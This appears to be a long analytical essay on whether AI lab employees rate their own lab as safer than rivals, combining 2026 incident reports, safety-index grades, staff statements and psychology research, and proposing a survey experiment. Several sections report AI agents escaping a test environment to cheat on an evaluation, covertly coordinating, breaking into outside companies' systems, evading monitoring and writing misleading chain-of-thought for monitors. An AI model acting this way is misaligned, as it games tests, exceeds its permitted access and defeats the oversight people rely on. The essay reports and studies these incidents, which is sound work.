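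Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The ties to lab staff might make METR's reviewers lenient, although their published criticisms were severe. These ties might also lead METR's staff to view Anthropic's people as favourably as Anthropic's own employees do, which would make them a poor check on bias in favour of a familiar lab.

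Anthropic also disclosed its own failures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several from the August report, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was about the filters that stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 but left them off for 133 million chats with contractors until April 2026.

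An employee who judged Anthropic by the filters on its public products would have overestimated its control during those eleven months. Employees at other labs who read about the missing filters would learn about Anthropic's mistake, but not whether their own lab had made it too.

### Grades for nine companies

METR's reviews concern a single company, so they can't show whether its staff would be right to rate it safer than others. The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies. For its Summer 2026 edition, researchers collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using published policies, model documents, test results and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven reviewers graded each area against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

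| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's employees would have some support for rating their lab as safer than a typical one, since it scored about a grade and a half above the other eight companies' average of 1.10. Its lead shrinks to half a grade against the average of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and even Meta could also each truthfully say that their company scored above the average of the other eight, but staff at the remaining five companies could not.

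Anthropic has no lead over OpenAI in existential safety, the area with the highest stakes, which covers a company's plans for controlling very advanced AI. Both got a D+. Anthropic did better in governance (B against C), current harms (B- against C) and sharing information (B+ against B-). Publishing how a model should behave lets outsiders criticise it, but does not by itself stop the model from doing harm. An employee who concluded from the overall grade that Anthropic was less likely than OpenAI to cause a catastrophe would be relying mostly on grades in areas other than existential safety.

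The grades measure a company's precautions, but risk also depends on its models' abilities. Suppose one lab's model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 70% of those catastrophes, leaving a 3% risk. A second lab's weaker model would have only a 2% chance without safeguards, and its poor safeguards prevent 10% of those catastrophes, leaving a 1.8% risk. The first lab deserves the better grade even though the second is safer. This is more than a theoretical possibility, since METR found that limited capabilities explained most of Anthropic's low risk.

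Mistral, the French company in last place, objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports its argument that businesses can build in whatever safety controls they need, and its warning about a "handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The objection has some merit, because closed companies ask the public to trust decisions it can't inspect. But anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safety controls, and criminals would have good reason to do so.

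Mistral's reply also shows how companies could all consider themselves safer than average without making a factual mistake. If Anthropic's staff think mainly about models escaping human control and Mistral's think mainly about a few companies gaining too much power, each group can rate its own company safest. Researchers could treat these answers as contradictory only if the survey named the harm.

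Some features of the index could affect the ranking. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Strict reviewers would probably lower everyone's grades without changing the order much. But two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire, and they took four of the bottom five places. Not answering lowered their scores on one indicator and left the reviewers with less evidence for others.

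### Staff who include their own lab in the danger

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a public warning, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

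Coxon worked at both labs, so he is unusually well placed to compare them. He also separates how well people understand a danger from how they act on it. If he is right, Anthropic's staff might have a more accurate field-wide estimate than OpenAI's but draw too much comfort from it. According to Chivers's (2026) summary in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon charges that Anthropic races because it believes it is the only responsible lab. That comes close to accusing its staff of the bias that the claim describes. But this is one former employee's view of his colleagues' motives, and he did not give a risk estimate for either company.

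Two of his colleagues agreed with much of what he wrote and kept their jobs. Hubinger repeated that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill everyone. He thought the company was trying its best but acknowledged that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

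Both men included Anthropic in the danger, but they did not say whether they thought it was as dangerous as its competitors. Hubinger could believe that no lab has a plan and that Anthropic is the most likely to find one. As Mowshowitz puts it, a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Hubinger could have written the same post whether he put the risk from future systems at 3% for Anthropic and 5% for a typical lab, or at 3% for both.

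In an essay published, according to Nolan, the day before Coxon's resignation, Pachocki also wrote that he believed no lab, including OpenAI, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. He wrote that OpenAI's tests showed this method becoming less reliable, because newer models are better at manipulating their written reasoning and can do more without writing any. He called GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than an earlier OpenAI model, but that comparison doesn't claim that OpenAI was ahead of its competitors.

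A statement about "no lab" is also a comfortable way to admit a problem, because it criticizes every lab equally. A reader at OpenAI could agree with it and still think the other labs were much further from a solution. Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with a belief that the danger comes from other labs, especially as Pachocki said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

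Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

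These employees were worried about particular systems at their own companies, which is unexpected if AI developers rate their own lab as safer. They may have been worried because they knew those systems well. That would fit MacKenzie's argument about the people closest to a technology, since an engineer who has watched a model deceive its monitors has seen something no outsider could. Staff at each company may therefore be less worried about the other company's unreleased models only because they have never tested them.

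Keeping a model unreleased also removes only part of the risk. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Unreleased models had already attacked other companies that summer, so an employee who assumed that an unreleased model was harmless would underestimate their lab's risk.

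Accounts disagree about how concern varies with rank. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", the opposite of what the hospital and refinery surveys would suggest. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Both accounts could be accurate if senior researchers are more worried than executives. Executives might also worry a great deal about AI in ten years but trust this year's model. Settling the question would require answers from people at every level about the same event and period.

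### OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the models had passed notes to one another for months beforehand and had also breached a second company. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity.

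According to Axios, the attack prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. The company's leaders had heard general warnings about AI for years, and some had given them, but this incident involved OpenAI's own models. The pause fits the earthquake studies, in which students stopped rating themselves as safer than others after experiencing an earthquake. It suggests that people at a lab can quickly change their view of its risk when the evidence concerns their own systems.

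However, a pause is only indirect evidence of what anyone believed. OpenAI might have paused to investigate a specific fault, to reassure regulators, or to limit its legal liability before selling shares to the public. Its leaders could have paused for any of these reasons while thinking that the incident had revealed a fixable mistake in one test and had barely changed the risk of a catastrophe. Employees might also have become much more worried without a pause.

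The pause did not end OpenAI's pursuit of stronger models. Nolan reports that on August 28 the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. In late September the company disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Resuming work may have been reasonable if engineers had fixed what went wrong, but the second escape suggests that they had not fixed enough or that newer agents had found another way out.

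Anthropic's staff also had reason to revise their view of their own lab after OpenAI's incident. Suppose an engineer there thinks there is a 10% chance that her lab's agents would attack outside systems to complete a task. She also thinks that if one frontier lab's agents would do this, there is an 80% chance that another's would, because the labs train them in similar ways. After learning about OpenAI's incident, she should raise her estimate for her own lab to 80%. Treating the incident as evidence only about OpenAI would be a serious mistake, the same one the factory workers made when they distanced themselves from a fire at another plant.

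On July 30, less than two weeks after the news about OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. If the earlier news prompted the search, as the timing suggests, this is a good example of a lab learning from a competitor's accident.

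The first search missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later found more transcripts in which a model had internet access, including one from January that revealed a fourth break-in. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. They found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An employee who checked after the first search might have felt sure that the company knew the full extent of the problem.

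Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models were online. In a letter to Congress, quoted in Calvin's list, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, which attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

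The two explanations should affect own-lab estimates very differently. If a partner's faulty configuration was the whole cause, Anthropic could fix it or change partners and return to its earlier estimate. If the models were also willing to do harm, the same thing could happen wherever they have access to real systems. People commonly explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character, so staff would be tempted to accept the first explanation. Anthropic's later post is evidence that they can correct this tendency.

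In his essay, Pachocki discussed an incident involving OpenAI's agents and others involving a competitor's model. He wrote that OpenAI's agents had kept to a rule against tricking people into helping them, but had "clearly failed" to avoid other actions that went against their training. He cited the incidents involving "a non-OpenAI model" as a likely example of a model bending good-sounding thoughts to justify what it wanted to do. He gave credit only to his own company's agents, but he criticised both and was using them to illustrate the weaknesses of two training methods, so the difference is too slight to show favouritism.

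The attack cannot show how a warning affects a typical lab. OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated after incidents involving their own models, so their reactions reflect both the news and direct experience. Staff at a lab with no known incident would provide a better comparison. If they raised their risk estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for their own lab, without checking whether its tests had the same weaknesses, that would fit the claim much better.

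### Who speaks publicly

The people quoted in the news are not a random sample of lab employees. Those who resign in protest are presumably more worried than those who stay. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so their job is to look for ways models fail. Mills's anonymous sources chose to talk to a reporter. People who think their lab is much safer than others have little reason to say so publicly, and reporters would seldom cover them if they did.

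A small difference in willingness to speak publicly can give a very misleading impression of what a lab's staff think. Suppose that 900 of a lab's 1,000 employees think it is safer than a typical lab, and 100 think it is more dangerous. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second speak publicly, the public will hear from nine employees who think the lab is safer and ten who think it is more dangerous. A reader would think that staff opinion was evenly divided.

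Money and fear may distort what employees say in the opposite direction. In September, Anthropic was reportedly seeking a stock-market valuation of close to $2 trillion and OpenAI more than $1 trillion, so employees with shares could lose a great deal by alarming investors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Somebody who shares Coxon's view but needs the income may never say so. Owning shares could also influence what employees believe, because it is unpleasant to think that one's savings depend on a reckless company.

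Nolan reports that more than 1,300 people at the labs, including some in senior research posts at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supported a July open letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. Their support is weak evidence of how they rate their own labs, because someone might sign out of fear of their employer's next model, or because they trust that model and fear everyone else's.

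Company leaders may have strategic reasons for what they say. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, said technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Warnings about the whole field can make a company seem honest and its products seem powerful. A company's admission that its own models broke into other companies is harder to explain as marketing, because it invites investigations and lawsuits.

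The public statements therefore show that not everyone at a frontier lab thinks the danger lies with other companies. Several people with detailed knowledge of their own lab's models said that those models worried them, and some made sacrifices to say so. It is not known how common this view is among their colleagues, or whether these people would still rate their own lab as safer than a typical competitor.

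## When rating one's own lab as safer is justified, and how to test it

Staff who rate their own lab as safer than a typical one may be right. Suppose every frontier lab's model would, without safeguards, have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one lab's safeguards prevent 70% of those catastrophes and a typical lab's prevent 40%, their risks are 3% and 6%. An employee with good evidence for both figures is justified in rating her lab as half as dangerous as a typical one.

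Better safeguards don't justify ignoring a warning, though. If new research shows that the models are twice as dangerous as everyone thought, the risk without safeguards is 20%, and the two labs' risks become 6% and 12%. Her lab is still safer, but she should double her estimate for it. A test therefore has to measure both the gap before a warning and how far each estimate moves afterwards. Several explanations other than wishful thinking can account for a gap, and some can also account for an own-lab estimate that stays the same after a warning.

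### One very dangerous lab

Suppose nine labs each carry a 1% risk and a tenth carries 20%. The mean is 2.9%, so staff at nine of the ten labs can correctly say that their own lab's risk is below the mean. At most half the labs can be below the median, and here none is, because the median is 1%. Survey designers should therefore specify whether they are asking about the mean or the median. Asked about the risk at a typical lab, an employee at one of the safer labs would answer 1% if they pictured the median lab, but 3.1% if they averaged the other nine.

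News about the tenth lab could then produce the claimed pattern without any bias. If staff at a safer lab learn that the tenth lab's risk is 40%, their mean estimate for the nine labs other than their own should rise from 3.1% to 5.3%, while their estimate for their own lab should stay at 1%. Asking them about another safe lab by name would reveal the reason, because their estimate for that lab would also stay at 1%.

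Asking people whether they are better than the median does not solve the problem either. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that a majority rating themselves above average is not enough to show overconfidence. Their working paper *Overconfidence?* (2007) illustrates this with drivers who start out knowing nothing about their own skill. A third never crash, a third have a 40% chance of crashing in a given period, and a third have an 80% chance. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident. Updating on this evidence by Bayes' rule, each of them should now expect a 22% chance of an accident, compared with 40% for the average driver. So 60% of drivers rank themselves above average without making any error in reasoning.

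Drivers who crashed should expect a 67% chance of crashing again, and the average estimate across all drivers is still 40%, which is correct. This is a good reason to ask lab staff for probabilities instead of ranks. If a good record explains their confidence, the gap between their risk estimates for their own lab and for the field should be largest at labs without incidents, and an incident at their own lab should shrink or reverse it. A warning that applied equally to every lab should still raise both estimates.

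Some evidence of overconfidence withstands this criticism. *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, by Benoit, Dubra and Moore, reports two experiments designed to address it. People who took easy quizzes ranked themselves higher than rational people who cared only about money would have. Some participants may just have enjoyed betting on themselves, and an easy quiz is very different from preventing a catastrophe. But the experiments show that researchers can detect overconfidence if they design the test for it.

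### What staff know about their own lab

People usually know more about themselves than about others, so they have less reason to move their estimates of others away from a first guess. *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (Moore and Small, 2007) argues that this can make people think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at difficult ones.

They tested the idea on 255 people, mostly students, who took an easy or a difficult ten-question trivia quiz. Before and after the quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score, for themselves and for someone else. On the easy quiz, where the average score was 8.5, participants afterwards expected 8.3 for themselves and 8.1 for the other person, a difference just short of statistical significance. On the difficult quiz, where the average score was 1.4, participants expected 2.6 for themselves and 3.5 for the other person.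 They overestimated their own scores but still thought they had done worse than others.

The same reasoning can produce a gap at AI labs. Suppose an engineer believes that half of all labs are careful, with a 1% risk, and half are careless, with a 7% risk. Knowing nothing else, she should estimate 4% for any lab. She then learns that her own lab is careful. Because labs resemble one another, she raises the chance that another lab is careful to 60%. Her estimates are now 1% for her own lab and 3.4% for a typical one.

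If every lab were careful, staff at each one could give those same two figures. They would be right about their own labs and too pessimistic about the others, but they would have reasoned well from what they knew, without wishful thinking. If every lab were careless, the same reasoning would lead staff to say 7% for their own lab and 4.6% for a typical one. Wishful thinking, by contrast, should push staff towards rating their own lab as safer in both cases.

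Unequal information can also explain why the engineer's estimate for her own lab doesn't change. Suppose she concludes from a report that another lab has only a 40% chance of being careful. Her estimate for a typical lab should rise from 3.4% to 4.6%, while her estimate for her own lab stays at 1%. But if she learns from the report that careful labs' safeguards often fail, she should raise both estimates. An audit of her own lab should affect her estimate for that lab most, and reliable information about other labs' safeguards should make her estimate for a typical lab more accurate. In their later experiments, Moore and Small found that better information about one's own performance strengthened the effects, while better information about other people's performance weakened them.

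Psychologists disagree about how much this explains. In *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, Chambers and Windschitl (2004) thought it played only a small part. They cited trivia experiments in which people said they knew more than a competitor about easy topics and less about difficult ones. When people rated themselves and the competitor separately, the ratings differed very little or not at all.

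Moore and Small reply that such experiments used vague scales and sometimes compared answers to different questions, such as how much people knew and how likely they were to win. In their own experiment, which asked for the number of correct answers, the quiz's difficulty accounted for about 14% of the variation in direct comparisons and 13% in the difference between separate estimates. Asking for the percentage chance of a clearly defined AI accident would be more like their questions than like asking for a vague rating of knowledge. But their participants had just taken the quiz, whereas lab staff may never find out how good their safeguards are.

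To test whether technical knowledge explains why staff rate their own lab as safer, researchers could compare answers from people in different jobs. Engineers who test a lab's safeguards may have good reason to rate it differently from other labs. Recruiters and salespeople at the same lab probably know much less about the safeguards, so if they favor their own lab by as much as the engineers do, technical knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They might still have heard the engineers' conclusions, so researchers should also ask them what their estimates are based on.

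### Choosing the lab that looks safest

People who worry about AI may join the lab they think is safest. They could then rate their own lab as safer than others before they have had time to become loyal to it. Suppose three labs each carry a 3% risk, but job applicants form only rough impressions of them. Each applicant is equally likely to put each lab at 2% or 4%, and joins one of those that seem safest. Seven in eight applicants will put at least one lab at 2%. Across all applicants, the average estimate will be 2.25% for the lab they join and about 3.4% for each of the other two.

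Applicants tend to choose labs whose risk they have underestimated, even though none of them has tried to flatter an employer. An applicant who understood how unreliable her impressions were would move all three estimates closer to 3%. If the labs really differed and applicants judged them well, the same process would lead many people to work at safer labs, and they would be right to rate their own lab as safer.

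If self-selection explains the gap, the gap should exist on an employee's first day, and a general warning after that should raise both estimates equally. Researchers could question people who have accepted a job but not started it, and again a year later. They could also survey staff who joined because the lab bought their company. Those employees had less choice of employer, so a similar gap among them would suggest self-selection was not the main cause.

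Resignations after a warning could distort the results. Suppose nine employees put their lab's risk at 2% and a tenth puts it at 12%, for an average of 3%. If the tenth resigns, the average falls to 2%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

### Misjudging a rare risk

Errors in estimating how common a danger is can also make unbiased people seem optimistic, as Harris and Hahn argued in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note* (2011). Harris and colleagues explain that people's guesses about probabilities tend to err towards the middle of the scale, so they overestimate rare events. When people combine this overestimate with accurate evidence about themselves, their estimates for themselves can average less than their estimate for the average person.

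Suppose 2% of new models have a dangerous hidden fault, but developers believe that 10% do. Each lab uses a test that flags 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. Given that belief, developers should estimate a 31% chance of a fault if the test flags their model and 2.7% if it doesn't. The test flags about 21% of models, so developers' estimates for their own models average 8.7%. On average, they therefore rate their own models as safer than a typical model, which they put at 10%, even though their average estimate is more than four times the true rate.

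A warning would then seem to raise developers' estimates for a typical model more than their estimates for their own, even though every developer has applied it fully to their own model. If the warning persuades developers that 20% of models have the fault, each developer's estimate for their own model should rise from 31% to 50% or from 2.7% to 5.9%. These estimates rise by an average of 6.6 percentage points, while the estimate for a typical model rises by ten.

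Questions about good events can help separate wishful thinking from errors of this kind. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students to compare their chances of experiencing 40 events with those of the average female student in their year. The students thought they were less likely than average to experience the bad events, but also good ones, such as receiving a good job offer before graduating. Many of the good events were rare. An event's perceived frequency accounted for 58% of the variation in the students' comparisons, while its desirability did not significantly help predict them.

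*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* argues that the statistical criticisms are less serious than they might seem. A survey of lab staff could still guard against the one about rare events by also asking about a rare good outcome, such as a lab's model leading to a cure for a major disease within five years. If staff thought their own lab was less likely than a typical one to produce either a cure or a catastrophe, rarity might explain both answers. If they thought it was more likely to produce the cure and less likely to cause the catastrophe, favouritism would be a better explanation, though a lab with excellent researchers might be better at both medicine and safety.

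### Attention and the size of the group

When a question draws people's attention to themselves, they may overlook what they know about others. Chambers and Windschitl call this egocentrism if it happens because people think more readily about themselves, and focalism if it happens because the question names someone as its subject. They describe an experiment by Eiser, Pahl and Prins (2001) in which students strongly favoured themselves when asked how they would do in a future exam compared with typical students, but less so when asked how typical students would do compared with them.

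People can rate one member of a group as better off than the rest even when they have no obvious reason to favour that member. Chambers and Windschitl also describe a study in which nursing students thought a randomly chosen nursing student was less likely than her peers to suffer certain misfortunes. A survey could similarly ask developers to compare a randomly chosen rival with "other labs". If they also rated that rival as safer, the form of the question would probably explain some of the favour they showed their own lab.

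Even changing the time period in the question can affect a direct comparison. Chambers, Windschitl and Suls (2003), in *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism*, asked 52 students how likely they were to experience certain events compared with the average student, on a scale from −4 to +4. For bad events, the average answer was −1.21 over a short period but −0.13 over a longer one. A longer period raises everybody's chances, so it should not by itself raise the students' risk relative to others. Their answers for good events rose by a similar amount. But they gave higher answers for good events than for bad ones overall, so wishful thinking may also have played a part.

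If AI developers respond in this way, they might say their lab was much less likely than others to cause an accident next month, but only slightly less likely to cause one in the next 20 years. A warning that made accidents seem more common could also lead developers to rate their own lab as relatively riskier, even if it raised their separate estimates for their own lab and for others equally. That is the opposite of what the claim predicts. According to *When good = better than average*, differences between oneself and others tend to be larger in direct comparisons than in separate estimates. Asking developers for a separate percentage for each lab would reduce this problem.

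Experiments with photographs of students showed that the size of the comparison group also matters. In one, Price and colleagues asked some participants to rate groups of 5, 10 and 15 people before rating individuals, and others to rate the individuals first. Participants rated the average member of a larger group as at greater risk only when they rated the groups first. It may therefore help to ask developers about several named labs individually before asking about a typical one. Group size cannot explain the whole gap, because participants also rated themselves as at lower risk than the other individuals.

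If group size alone caused the gap, developers would estimate a higher average risk for ten labs than for three. A warning would not change this difference, measured on a suitable scale, unless it also made developers think of more labs.

### An experiment with lab staff

No known study has asked AI lab staff to estimate both field-wide risk and their own lab's risk before and after a warning. Researchers could do so by recruiting staff at several labs and randomly assigning people within each lab to different messages. Random assignment would make the groups similar in loyalty, knowledge and prior worry, apart from chance differences.

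Each participant would first estimate the field-wide risk, then the risk from a named rival, their own lab and a typical other lab. They would repeat these estimates after reading their message. All four estimates would cover the same event and period, such as an AI system causing at least 50 deaths within five years, and would assume the same level of regulation. Researchers would specify whether to count misuse and accidents involving several labs.

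The first group would read an article of similar length about something unrelated to AI risk. Its answers would show how much estimates change just because people answer twice. A second group would read a warning about a weakness in a training method that all the labs use. A warning about AI in general, with no information about the causes of the risk, would be a poor choice because nobody could say how much it should change the estimate for any particular lab.

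Researchers should have two groups of a lab's staff read about different incidents at a rival. The first group reads about an incident the rival caused by leaving a model's files unprotected, and the second about one caused by a fault in software that every lab uses. The shared fault gives staff more reason to raise their risk estimate for their own lab. If neither group changes that estimate, but the second group raises its estimate for a typical lab, staff are probably distancing themselves from news that applies to them. The incidents should be real, because false reports about a competitor would be unethical and could spread.

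The last group would predict the results of an outside audit of their own lab, such as the share of simulated attacks that the lab's monitoring caught, and then read the audit. A result of 70% would be bad news for someone who expected 90% and good news for someone who expected 50%. If staff lower their estimates of their own lab's risk after good news but barely raise them after equally strong bad news, they are giving more weight to the good news.

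Researchers also need an independent judgement of how far each message should move the estimates for each lab. They could ask technical experts with no ties to the labs to judge this after reading the same material and confidential descriptions of each lab's safeguards. The experts might be wrong, so researchers should collect their answers separately and publish how much they disagree. Staff should have a chance to explain any relevant evidence that the experts lack.

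Comparing two labs' answers to the named-rival question provides a further check. Suppose staff at Lab A estimate a 2% risk from A and a 4% risk from B, while staff at Lab B estimate 4% for A and 2% for B. A real difference between the labs cannot explain why each group gives its own lab the lower figure, but unequal information could. If the disagreement remains after both groups have studied the same detailed audits of both labs, loyalty or wishful thinking becomes a more likely explanation.

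### Measuring the change

The main comparison should use log-odds, because the estimates will start at different levels. Odds are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. In the hidden-fault example, the warning multiplied the odds by 2.25 for a typical model, a model the test had flagged and a model it had not. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.81 in every case, correctly showing that developers treated their own models like everyone else's.

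For each person, researchers would calculate the change in log-odds for a typical lab and subtract the change for their own lab. If someone's typical-lab estimate goes from 4% to 8% and their own-lab estimate from 2% to 4%, the changes are 0.74 and 0.71, so the difference is close to zero. If their own-lab estimate stays at 2%, the difference is 0.74. Researchers would then compare each group's average difference with that of the group that read the unrelated article.

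Researchers need a rule for answers of zero, because the log-odds of zero are undefined. They might record zero as one in a million, but then someone who moved from zero to 0.1% would raise their log-odds by 6.9, about ten times as much as someone who doubled a small estimate. A few such people could determine the result. It would be safer to ask everyone for an answer in the form "1 in X", set the rule in advance, and check that the conclusion also holds for the median participant.

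The experiment would need many participants to detect a modest effect. Suppose the average difference is 0.3 standard deviations larger after a warning than after the unrelated article. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Five groups would need 875 people in total. If one in five failed to finish, researchers would have to recruit about 1,100. Using a stricter threshold, because four messages are each compared with the unrelated article, would raise the requirement to about 250 people per group before dropouts.

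Colleagues may discuss the messages, so each person should complete the main experiment in one sitting. Researchers could instead give everyone in a team the same message, but teammates' answers would probably resemble one another. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' answers, the experiment would need 45% more people. A follow-up a month later could show whether the effect lasted, although people who had read different messages might have discussed them by then.

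### Which results would support the claim

Researchers should agree on how to interpret the results before collecting any answers. The main possibilities are:

| Message | Typical-lab estimate | Own-lab estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning about a shared method | Rises | Rises equally | Evidence against the claim |
| General warning about a shared method | Rises | Barely changes | Supports the claim, unless staff had already checked their lab for the weakness |
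| General warning about a shared method | Barely changes | Barely changes | The warning was too weak to test the claim |
| Incident caused by the rival's own mistake | Barely changes | Barely changes | Justified, if the estimate for that rival rises |
| Incident caused by shared software | Rises | Barely changes | Supports the claim, unless the lab had already fixed the fault |
| Audit of own lab, worse than expected | Rises slightly or not at all | Rises | Justified |
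| Audit of own lab, worse than expected | Barely changes | Barely changes | Suggests bias if staff respond strongly to equally informative good news |

The field-wide estimate would help explain these results, but it could not replace the typical-lab estimate. This is because a warning about how several companies' systems might interact could raise the field-wide estimate without changing the estimate for any individual lab.

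A small experiment could easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result alone would not refute the claim. With 175 people per group, the margin of error would be about 0.21 standard deviations either way. If the measured difference were zero, researchers could therefore rule out an effect as large as 0.3 but not one of 0.1, though an effect that small might matter little in practice.

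Even a clear result in favour of the claim would not prove that staff were protecting their self-image, because they might have paid less attention to how the warning applied to their own lab. Researchers could test this by asking half the participants to list the ways the weakness could affect their own lab before answering again. If this raised their own-lab estimates, inattention would be a likely cause, and labs would have a simple remedy.

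### Anonymity, pressure and refusals

Staff may give a low estimate of their own lab's risk because they fear their employer will see their answer. A university or another outside body should therefore run the survey on its own website, without collecting names. It should not publish results for small groups, since a description like "a safety researcher who joined in March" may fit only one person. Participants could create their own codes so that their answers can be linked over time. They should be able to take part on their own devices, outside the company's network.

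Researchers could measure the remaining pressure by randomly assigning staff to receive the invitation from either the outside body or their employer, with the same promise of anonymity. If those invited by their employer gave lower risk estimates for their own lab, some of the apparent optimism would probably come from caution about what to say.

A coin toss can give people stronger protection on one sensitive question. Everyone tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails answer truthfully whether they think their lab is more dangerous than a typical one. If 60% of all answers are "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20%. A "yes" doesn't reveal what a person believes, since it could come from the coin, while a "no" does but is the answer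 an employer would prefer. This method needs about six times as many people as a direct question to get an equally precise estimate, so it would suit a large survey better than the main experiment.

Refusals to take part affect the estimate of the gap's size more than the comparison between messages. Suppose 40% of a lab's staff take part and 70% of those rate their lab as safer. Depending on what the others think, the true share of all staff who rate it as safer could be from 28% to 88%. The random comparison would still be fair among participants, provided they agreed to take part before learning which message they would receive. It could become unfair if more people quit after reading a critical audit than after reading the unrelated article, so researchers should report dropouts separately for each group.

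A whole lab might also refuse to take part. Researchers could try to recruit its staff directly, but those who agreed might be unusually worried or unusually loyal. Researchers would also have no audit to show these staff unless the lab had already let outsiders in. They would therefore learn little about that lab, and without it, the remaining labs' gaps in percentage points would no longer have to cancel out, even if every estimate were accurate.

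### Checking the estimates against what happens

Researchers can test staff's safety ratings without waiting for a catastrophe by scoring their predictions of smaller events. For each lab, staff could estimate the chance that an outside audit will find a particular serious weakness, or that one of the lab's models will gain unauthorised access to another organisation's computers within a year. The same auditors should use the same methods at every lab, because a lab that searches harder for problems will find more.

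A standard way to score such predictions is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an incident happened, someone who had given it a 10% chance would score 0.81, and someone who had given it a 40% chance would score 0.36. If staff underestimated the risk at their own lab, then over many predictions they would see more incidents there than they had expected. Researchers could then check whether the same staff had also underestimated the risk at other labs.

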